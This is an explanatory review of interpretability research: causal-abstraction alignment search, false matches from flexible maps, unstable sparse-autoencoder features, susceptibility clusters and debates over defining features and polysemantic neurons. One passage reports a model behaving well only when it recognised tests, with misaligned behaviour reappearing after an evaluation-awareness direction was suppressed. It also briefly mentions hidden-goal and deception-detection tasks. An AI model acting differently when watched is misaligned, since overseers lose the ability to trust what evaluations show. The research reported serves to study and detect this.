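| Base with the source's x₁, copied along the tilted axis | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1 |

*Distributed alignment search* finds suitable axes by gradient descent. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates each variable gets. For each pair of inputs, the method rotates both states, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. The loss is −log p(y*), where y* is the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Training adjusts the rotation to lower this loss and keeps the network's weights fixed. The researcher then measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the training didn't use. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca,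 also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports perfect matches for two yes-or-no variables: whether two objects are equal, and whether one word entails another. The state for entailment turned out to break down into representations of the individual words, but the state for equality did not. An algorithm can therefore match a network perfectly and still leave out finer structure.

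### Why an unrestricted map can match almost anything

The definition doesn't require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions.

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. No layer has the same state for two different inputs.
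3. At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. For instance, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability one, if we ignore rounding.

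The addition example shows how the proof works for a network that adds all three numbers in one step and never computes a + b. The network's state is different for every input, so a map can give each state new coordinates, any one of which identifies the whole input. One of these coordinates is assigned to S. After a swap, that coordinate identifies (4, 5, 6) and the others identify (1, 2, 3). No ordinary run produces this mixture, so the map can send it to any unused state of the network. The two inputs determine the algorithm's answer, 12, so the map sends the mixture to a state from which the network outputs 12. There are infinitely many such states, so every mixture can have its own.

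Here the map does the addition. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and turn a suitable state into an output. A rotation can't be tailored to each mixture in this way because it applies the same linear rule to every state.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) relates the theorem to an older dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. Many philosophers assumed that requiring the right causes and counterfactuals would block this argument. The theorem strengthens the argument, because the matches it constructs pass a test based on interventions.

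### Matching untrained networks

The theorem proves only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. In their first task, a network receives four vectors and should answer "true" if the first two are equal and the last two are equal, or if neither pair is equal. They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons to over 99 per cent accuracy, then tried to learn a map between it and an algorithm that checks each pair separately and compares the results.

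With rotations, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two results are no longer easy to separate there. With a nonlinear map (a reversible neural network), accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where in the network the two results are easy to separate. The most complex maps also reached over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

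For one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes everything else in a single step, interchange accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every map. The limitation was probably in the map rather than the network. The nonlinear map fitted over 99 per cent of its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but no more than 55 per cent when there were 1.28 million.

The second task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the two names recur in the same order or the reverse order, then picks the answer accordingly. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps scored 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, though only the two largest models learn the task. In the largest, which begins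 to learn it around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, while rotations came close only once training was complete. The theorem doesn't cover untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so in that respect these results are worse for unrestricted maps than the theorem is.

A third experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The function "(A and B) or (B and C)" is equivalent to "B and (A or C)", so a network can compute it either way. The researchers trained networks to hold the intermediate results of one version in particular neurons, then tested both versions.

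| Version trained into the network | Rotation, same version | Rotation, other version | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A and B) or (B and C) | About 100% | About 75% | Almost no difference between versions |
| B and (A or C) | About 100% | About 65% | 100% for both |

This is good evidence that a restricted map can identify the right algorithm and that an unrestricted one can't. But the training had placed the intermediate results in separate neurons, where they were easy to find with a rotation. They may be harder to find after ordinary training.

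### Restricting the map and testing it on new inputs

Allowing only rotations or other linear maps would exclude the construction in the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which networks apparently do not. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled way to weigh the two. Researchers who train probes had the same argument years earlier and never settled it.

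Another reply is to test the map on new inputs, since a lookup table has no entries for them. In the main experiment on names, the test sentences were new but the names were not. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even the complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and rotations still did fairly well. Testing on new names therefore ruled out the false match with the untrained model but not the plausible match with the trained one.

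Testing on new inputs doesn't always work, however. In the equality task the vectors were random, so the test inputs were new, yet complex maps still exceeded 80 per cent on untrained networks. The maps must have learned something about equality that carries over to new vectors. Testing on new inputs can detect a map that has memorised answers, but it may not detect one that has learned to compute them. Running the same search on an untrained network is a useful control for both.

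### When even a linear map misleads

In November 2026, several of the same researchers showed in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that linear maps can also produce false matches. They imagine a language model with one extra neuron, g, that is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. Nothing in the model reads this neuron. Another direction, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive. For both "the man" and "the woman", n is −1 because both are singular.

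Now describe each state by the coordinates g and n − g. This is a reversible linear map.

| State | g | n − g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | 0 | −1 | Singular |
| "The woman" | 1 | −2 | −1 | Singular |
| "The man", with g copied from "the woman" | 1 | 0 | 1 | Plural |

In this swap, the map creates the apparent link between gender and the model's choice of "is" or "are". It keeps n − g fixed when g changes, so n has to change as well. A rotation by 45 degrees would raise n only from −1 to 0 in this example, but Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also create such links under stricter conditions.

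They found this false link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They also tested a more believable hypothesis, that Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers by recording whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so copying the carry state from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations had not reliably produced this effect, but the more flexible maps did.

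Removing the two-dimensional part of the state that the map found lowered accuracy on ordinary addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1. Later layers may have compensated, so the model may still use this part. But Sutter and colleagues could also link the carry signal to changes other than 10, which makes it unlikely that the map found a real step in the calculation.

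A tighter limit on linear maps might help. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. The map in the table stretches some vectors by a factor of about 1.6, so that limit would rule it out. One could also check whether ordinary inputs already lie in the region that produces the matching output, as they do for a real feature such as whether the subject is singular or plural. "The woman" does not lie in the region for plural verbs until someone performs the swap.

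### Starting from a hypothesis or from measurements

A hypothesis can have low interchange accuracy and still be right for some inputs. If swaps succeed among 80 per cent of the inputs and fail whenever any other input is involved, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether swapping their states has the effect the hypothesis predicts, then trains a classifier to recognise the groups. In a toy logic task, repeating this process helped to refine the hypothesis.

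Like susceptibility clusters, each of these groups contains inputs that the network appears to treat alike, but the groups depend on an algorithm that someone proposed beforehand. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which also argues that several algorithms can fit one network, calls this order of work "what-then-where". The hypothesis can fail clearly because it predicts an exact output for every swap, but this approach can only test structure that somebody has thought of. Wang and colleagues found the spacing fin by mapping responses, and few people would have proposed it in advance.

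Clustering could supply the hypotheses. Pythia-14M's cluster of names in closing HTML tags suggests that the model keeps the name of the opening tag available until the closing tag. A researcher could look for the internal state that holds this name, copy it from a text that opens with `<div>` into one that opens with `<a>`, and check whether the model closes the tag with `</div>`. The test should include tag names that were not used to learn the map, and the same search should fail on an untrained copy of the model.

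## Does any definition pick out a single structure?

Suppose an algorithm passes the test on closing HTML tags, and another researcher then finds a different algorithm that passes it on the same network. If the two algorithms can't both be right, the test hasn't established how the network works. The same problem affects any definition of structure that two incompatible accounts can satisfy.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, extends the term to explanations of neural networks. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons. An explanation of a network's attention heads therefore doesn't conflict with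 an explanation of its individual weights merely because the second is more detailed.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

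Starting from circuits, they ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted and kept the parts that still gave every correct answer. They then looked for consistent ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND or OR. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or 45,543 in all.

They started from algorithms, writing down two ways to build XOR from simpler gates and then searching for neurons that held the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

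A made-up network with a single hidden layer shows how one neuron can be interpreted in two ways. For inputs a and b, its three hidden neurons compute ReLU(a + b), ReLU(a + b − 1) and ReLU(1 − a − b). The output is 0.5 + 0.5n₁ − 1.5n₂ − 0.5n₃, where n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the neurons' activations.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
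| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 takes three values but a logic gate has only two, so someone has to decide which values count as "on". If both 1 and 2 count, neuron 1 is an OR gate, and the output is 1 when neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off. If only 2 counts, neuron 1 is an AND gate, and the output is 1 when all three neurons are off. Both interpretations give the right answer for every input.

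A swap can rule out one of these readings. Suppose any output above 0.4 counts as a 1, and we run the network on (0, 0) but copy in neuron 1's activation from a run on (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 0.5, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. An AND gate would be off in both runs, and copying its state should change nothing, so the AND reading is wrong. But swaps don't always leave only one reading, since all 159 of the mappings passed them.

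As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of one circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

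These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Many of the circuits may differ only in connections that hardly matter, and XOR has so few inputs that a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Choosing the simplest explanation would shorten the list, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a quite different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, which is a requirement of causal abstraction that interchange accuracy omits.

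### Different features from the same model

Sparse autoencoders are easy to test for identifiability, because two of them can be trained on the same activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M. The two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

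Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize the average similarity of the pairs, once using the weights that detect each feature and once using the directions that write it back. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

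They then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer, and about 35 per cent of the features still appeared in only one of the nine. Some of these have a clear meaning. For example, one responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicts quite well when it will be active. Its partner in the second autoencoder responds to small groups of characters inside longer words. So a feature can be easy to interpret even though finding it depended on the random starting weights. The language model was the same each time, so these differences come from the method.

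A larger sparse autoencoder doesn't solve the problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while one that made it worse duplicated something already there. They found many features of both kinds, and some of the duplicates combined several features of the smaller autoencoder.

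Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and large ones contain entries that can be broken down further. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

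### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders would also find features in untrained networks. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, some trained and some with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the feature.

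In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The scores fell to nearly chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A network with random weights evidently preserves enough of the text's regularities to produce features that someone can describe.

In trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoder may therefore be correctly describing the random network as a system that passes on information about individual tokens. Even so, a feature's high score is not evidence that the model learned it in training.

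### What stays the same across seeds

More recent results are less discouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared, on average, in about 75 per cent of the others. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the model, layer and dictionary size differed, and a match here required only similar writing directions.

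The unstable features also mattered less, since removing four times as many of them as stable ones did much less damage to the model's predictions. But even with longer training, about 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, even though the remaining features could still have good descriptions. Checking whether features reappear can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one where description scores can't. But stable features aren't necessarily better. Autoencoders with the older penalty described earlier had almost no unstable features, yet they explained 83 per cent of the variance, compared with 89 per cent for the main type at about the same sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues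 that autoencoders can also function similarly without having the same features.

The unstable features differ individually from run to run, but together they span nearly the same lower-dimensional region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

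*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation for curved arrangements. Language models place the days of the week roughly in a circle. One autoencoder might cover that circle with a feature for each day, and another with overlapping features for parts of the week, and neither would be wrong. This explanation probably doesn't cover every unstable feature, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that theirs does.

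### How much do response clusters depend on the settings?

Gordon and colleagues have not published a comparable test for their 510 susceptibility clusters. Their method involves at least six choices that could affect the result.

| Choice | Setting for Pythia-14M | Published evidence of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 32 | None |
| Neighbours of each input | 45 | A statement that reasonable changes matter little, without figures |
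| Upper limit on conductance | None in the listed algorithm | The same statement, again without figures |
| Starting inputs for the searches | Random | No comparison of repeated runs |
| Sampler | nβ = 3, γ = 300 | One comparison, with nβ = 0 |
| Training run | One | None |

The choice of components affects which inputs are neighbours. Gordon and colleagues describe their 32 components as attention heads, but Pythia-14M has only 24 heads. They probably also included the six MLPs and the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. Suppose three inputs have the responses (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0), where the last number is the response of an MLP. The first input is nearer to the third, at a distance of 1.4, than to the second, at a distance of 2. Without the MLP, the first two inputs have identical responses.

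The number of neighbours matters most for small clusters. The smallest cluster the algorithm accepts has 20 members, so at most 19 of each member's 45 neighbours can be inside it, and at least 26 must be outside. If all edges had the same weight, the cluster's conductance would be at least 26/45, or about 0.58. With ten neighbours for each input, the same 20 inputs could form a completely separate group. In practice, closer neighbours have more weight, which reduces this effect, but a different number of neighbours could still change which small patterns become clusters.

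Gordon and colleagues list a conductance threshold among the settings that can be varied within reason with little effect, but neither their algorithm nor their table of settings includes one, so it is unclear what they varied. They could show how much a threshold matters by reporting how many of the 510 clusters remain as it gets stricter.

The order of the searches may matter too. Two starting inputs in the same region can lead to different groups, and an input on the border between two groups may go to whichever the algorithm finds first. The published steps remove the members of a cluster from the list of possible starting inputs but don't specify whether to remove them from the graph as well. Gordon and colleagues state that each input belongs to only one cluster, which suggests that they are removed from the graph. Repeating the run on the same response matrix would take little compute,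 and one could count how many pairs of inputs that share a cluster in one run also share one in the other.

### The sampler and the training run

Some dependence on the sampler is part of the definition, because Baker and colleagues define a local susceptibility at a chosen inverse temperature. Changing the temperature therefore changes the quantity itself. Researchers still need a reason to choose one temperature over another. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes a search over step size, nβ and γ for settings that give stable sampling at every snapshot of a model, but leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

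The sampler's settings can change which distinctions appear. With the usual settings, Pythia-14M has separate clusters for the `<` that opens an HTML tag and the `</` that begins a closing tag. With nβ = 0, Gordon and colleagues found a cluster for `</` but none for the opening `<`. But setting nβ to 0 removes the loss entirely, so this comparison doesn't show what would happen if nβ were 2 or 5.

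Ji and colleagues found that some models may have no good setting. They tried four versions of the standard settings on Pythia-1B, with 48 sampling runs for each, and none of the runs ended in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. A pull towards the trained weights strong enough to keep the runs there also made the influence of the loss negligible, although the loss is supposed to reveal the structure. This result is a good reason to check Pythia-14M, but it doesn't show that the clusters are wrong, because Ji and colleagues were estimating learning coefficients in a much larger model, with a slightly different sampler.

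Ji and colleagues' own sampler avoids this problem. With it, doubling or halving the temperature or the typical size of the changes hardly affected the ranking of components (all rank correlations were at least 0.975). The scale on which they measured the weights mattered more. When they changed it, the rank correlation between a component's coefficient and the effect of removing the component rose from 0.64 to 0.86, although the new scale also altered the size of the changes.

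If a definition picks out different structures in two training runs, the networks themselves may really differ. The induction result held in four runs of a smaller model, but Gordon and colleagues clustered the inputs for only one run of Pythia-14M. Van der Wal and colleagues have released nine more runs, so a researcher could compare the clusters across runs without training new models.

### When can several descriptions all be right?

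One reply to these findings is that a network's structure may have several correct descriptions, just as a map can give a town's position in degrees or in metres from a landmark. A formula converts one into the other. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities but predict the same motions.

The reply works well for unstable features that span the same plane. Suppose an activation has the coordinates (1, 1) in that plane. One autoencoder represents it as one unit east and one unit north, and another as about 1.41 units north-east. Each representation converts exactly into the other, so the plane is a property of the network, and only the choice of axes differs between the autoencoders.

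The choice matters again when researchers remove features, because removing "east" leaves (0, 1), while removing "north-east" leaves (0, 0). A researcher can describe both edits with either autoencoder, and the results will be the same as long as the researcher specifies the change to the activation. But neither autoencoder is evidence that "east" is a unit of the model's own computation.

Two descriptions are not equivalent if they predict different results for some intervention, even one nobody has tried. The AND and OR readings of neuron 1 agree on every ordinary run, but a single swap shows that only one can be right. The reply also doesn't help when the conversion itself performs the computation, as in the unrestricted maps that can match an algorithm to almost any network.

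It also fails for claims about what a network lacks. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that a complete list of features would let researchers verify that a model will never lie. When about a third of the features in one dictionary appear in none of eight others, a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

For susceptibilities, the reply is more convincing when applied to the response matrix than to the clusters. Once researchers choose the components, observable, inputs and local posterior, the matrix has a single correct value, which they can estimate with some sampling error. Singular value decomposition then gives a unique set of patterns, apart from their signs, unless two are equally strong. Baker and colleagues' formal definition is therefore identifiable relative to those choices.

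Two clusterings of that matrix can both be right if one subdivides the groups of the other. If their boundaries cross, researchers need to test a prediction on which the clusterings differ, such as which inputs the network will perform worse on after researchers alter certain components. Without such a test, they have little reason to attribute the exact boundaries to the network.

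## What is gained and lost when structure has no formal definition?

Many interpretability researchers don't mind that clusters lack exact boundaries, because they think it is too early to define structure. They expect that a definition written now would describe only the few networks that people have studied closely, and that it might lead researchers to overlook any structure those networks lack.

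*Zoom In* is the best-known statement of this attitude. At the time, the field had no shared way of judging results. Some researchers wanted to score interpretability methods on a benchmark, and others wanted to test explanations on users. Olah's team wanted interpretability to become a natural science like biology or chemistry, according to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter article on the essay. Biologists can describe an organ, trace what supplies it and see what happens when it fails, without first agreeing on what counts as an organ. The team likewise described how an image model assembles a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and used "feature" and "circuit" as names for things they kept finding.

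### Candidate definitions of a feature

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and others at Anthropic considered three definitions of a feature and found fault with each.

Defining a feature as any function of the input would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", though researchers regarded it as a mixture of two features. The definition also doesn't explain why the same features keep turning up in different networks.

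A feature could be defined as a property that people understand. This fits the examples in *Zoom In*, but a network that predicts the shapes of proteins might rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed, and this definition would exclude it.

Their last candidate definition of a feature was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This allows for unfamiliar properties and probably excludes mixtures. They admitted that the definition is slightly circular, and it also refers to a network that may not exist, so nobody can apply it directly to the network being studied. Cammarata later trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that one neuron for all cars in a small network is replaced by neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. "Car" might therefore be a feature at one size and not at another,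 and the definition doesn't specify which size to use.

Elhage and colleagues wrote the paper with this last definition in mind, but added that it was probably important not to commit to any definition too early.

The word "feature" is still used loosely. The introductory page *What are circuits in interpretability?* lists four uses of it in machine learning. The choice between them affects even the claim behind superposition, that a layer can have more features than neurons.

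| Meaning of "feature" | Can a layer have more features than neurons? |
|---|---|
| A property of the input data | Yes, because texts have countless properties, whether or not the network represents them |
| Whatever has a whole neuron to itself | No, by definition |
| Any function of the neurons' activations | Yes, always, because there are infinitely many such functions |
| A function of the activations that people can understand | That depends on how much people can understand |

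None of these makes the claim a testable statement about what the network does. Testing it requires another condition, for example that later layers recover each feature from the activations and use it.

### Judging research by what it achieves

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) advise researchers to choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, and then a *proxy task* that can be measured on today's models and tracks progress towards that goal. They concede that this approach is broader than what people usually mean by mechanistic interpretability, but add that "Semantics are unimportant here."

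Their leading example comes from Anthropic, where researchers tested the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When the researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need to decide whether this direction was a feature to show that subtracting it changed the behaviour.

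In this example, the pragmatic approach also leaves open how to interpret the 8 per cent. It could be how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, or it could partly result from other effects of the subtraction. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would help distinguish these explanations. But the more the conclusion depends on what the direction represents, the more the researchers need an account of the model's internal structure.

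Proxy tasks can also test understanding. In one that Nanda and colleagues recommend, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who don't know the goal try to discover it. The task has a correct answer, which most interpretability research lacks. But a badly chosen task can mislead researchers much as a badly chosen definition can. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can optimise a proxy until it stops measuring what they care about. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could score perfectly and miss any model that deceives more carefully.

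The susceptibility clusters would face a demanding test under this standard. Nanda and colleagues don't consider tiny language models a good default setting, because findings in them may be quirks that don't carry over to larger models, and they ask more of projects that use them. But they say they would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked on a task that matters.

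Several readers thought the approach would discourage important discoveries. One commenter asked how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work in advance by its practical effects. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do. Another commenter quoted the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who held that a paradigm gains its status by solving a few problems that its practitioners consider acute. On that view, researchers could eventually choose definitions based on success at shared tasks.

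### Can a definition come too early?

Induction heads are the best example of the benefit of exploring before defining. Elhage and colleagues found them by starting with the smallest transformers they could build and looking for "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks", without a criterion for what would count as one. The precise definition, a test on random tokens, came only the following year, when researchers already knew what they wanted to test for. The test let researchers look for the same kind of head in models too large to read by hand.

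Nanda and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders as a warning. Much of their team's work in 2024 went into these, and they measured progress by how closely an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active directions. They could reduce the error, but they couldn't work out how low it had to be for the autoencoder to be useful.

The score was also easy to misread. Researchers often reported the share of the loss that an autoencoder "recovers", compared with deleting the layer's output. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 without the layer and to 2.4 when the autoencoder's version replaces the original activations. The autoencoder has recovered 7.6 of the 8 units, or 95 per cent. But a much weaker model might also have a loss of 2.4, so a high percentage can hide a large drop in performance. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated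 that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. In the discussion that followed, Nanda wrote that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

Testing autoencoders on tasks was more informative. Nanda and colleagues had expected classifiers that use a few autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly did not. Autoencoders were, however, good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's representation of whether it can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

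The lack of a definition was partly to blame for the trouble. The team kept optimising reconstruction error largely because nobody could say what a correct set of features would be. A premature definition may also have contributed, since the autoencoder's objective assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. In either case, an early check of the score against something researchers cared about would have helped.

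### The cost of loose words

Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers use even the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic work makes a causal claim about a model. In the broad technical sense, it is any study of a model's internals. In the two cultural senses, "mechanistic interpretability" refers either to one community of researchers with its own history or to the whole field of interpretability. A probe that reads parts of speech from activations is mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one, so two people who accept all of a paper's findings can still disagree about whether it explains a mechanism.

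A more serious problem is that researchers often have no correct answer to score a method against. They build toy networks partly to get around this, but they can be wrong about those too. One example is the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions on which Braun, Bushnaq and others tested parameter decomposition. It predicted better than a network that handled only 50 of the functions would, so it seemed to compute in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the advantage to noise in the residual stream. The noise mixed the inputs together, which in effect added an unintended mixture of inputs to the answers the network was trained to produce. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. So it is less clear than it seemed what a successful decomposition of this network should look like.

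False positives are hard to recognise for a similar reason. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field with brain imaging in 2009, when researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for their number, and found some that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 10,000 tests of a dead brain will produce about 500 apparent responses.

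The brain scan study of a dead salmon was convincing because everyone agreed that a dead fish feels nothing, so any apparent response had to be an error. Interpretability researchers use untrained networks as a similar check, but the features that autoencoders find there may be real, because even an untrained network passes on information about its input. Researchers have to decide whether merely passing on that information counts as structure before they can call the finding a mistake.

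### Are neurons already clean?

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay started a dispute in which it is hard to separate questions of fact from questions of definition. He argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread a few early examples of *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. The accepted explanation for these neurons was superposition.

Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways for a neuron to be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, features lie along perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. Feature A raises both neurons by 0.71, while feature B raises the first by 0.71 and lowers the second by the same amount. The first neuron responds to both features, but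 a later layer can add the two activations and multiply by 0.71, which gives 1 when A is present and 0 when only B is. The layer has no superposition, because it has no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore can't establish how much superposition a network has, and legible neurons wouldn't prove that other parts of the network have none.

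Other researchers can check some of Cammarata's claims. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. Anyone with the model could test this by showing it V shapes on other objects, and cats and cars with the V edited out.

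*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car detector appeared to spread its signal over a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah found this circuit in 2019 and took it as a case of the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. Checking whether later neurons read it is a good test of superposition because it concerns what the network does with the signal and doesn't require anyone to decide how many meanings a neuron has.

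His largest experiment concerns InceptionV1's last layer, where early researchers could interpret almost no neurons. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that a network of that size doesn't have to mix unrelated concepts, but weaker evidence about the original network, because the new architecture could have removed superposition as well as the other problems. So he also retrained the original design and followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, which he says grew into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

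He calls this growth *recursive generalisation*. In one case, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might count two unrelated meanings, while someone who watched it grow would probably count one. This part of the dispute depends on what counts as a single function. Whichever definition is used, the theory also predicts that the neuron will respond to "diy" before it responds to the full phrase. If networks put unrelated concepts together only because they run out of neurons, there would be no reason to expect this intermediate step.

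The figures in the debate are based on quite different standards. Cammarata contrasts his own estimates with 2023 results from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Shone and Dunlap add another measure.

| Neurons | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small one-layer model, Anthropic, 2023 | Score out of 14 for how interpretable a neuron is | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the most generous measure | About 1.7% |
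| Qwen3-32B, Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Smaller samples, Cammarata, 2026 | Neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures, judging by strong activations | About 97% |
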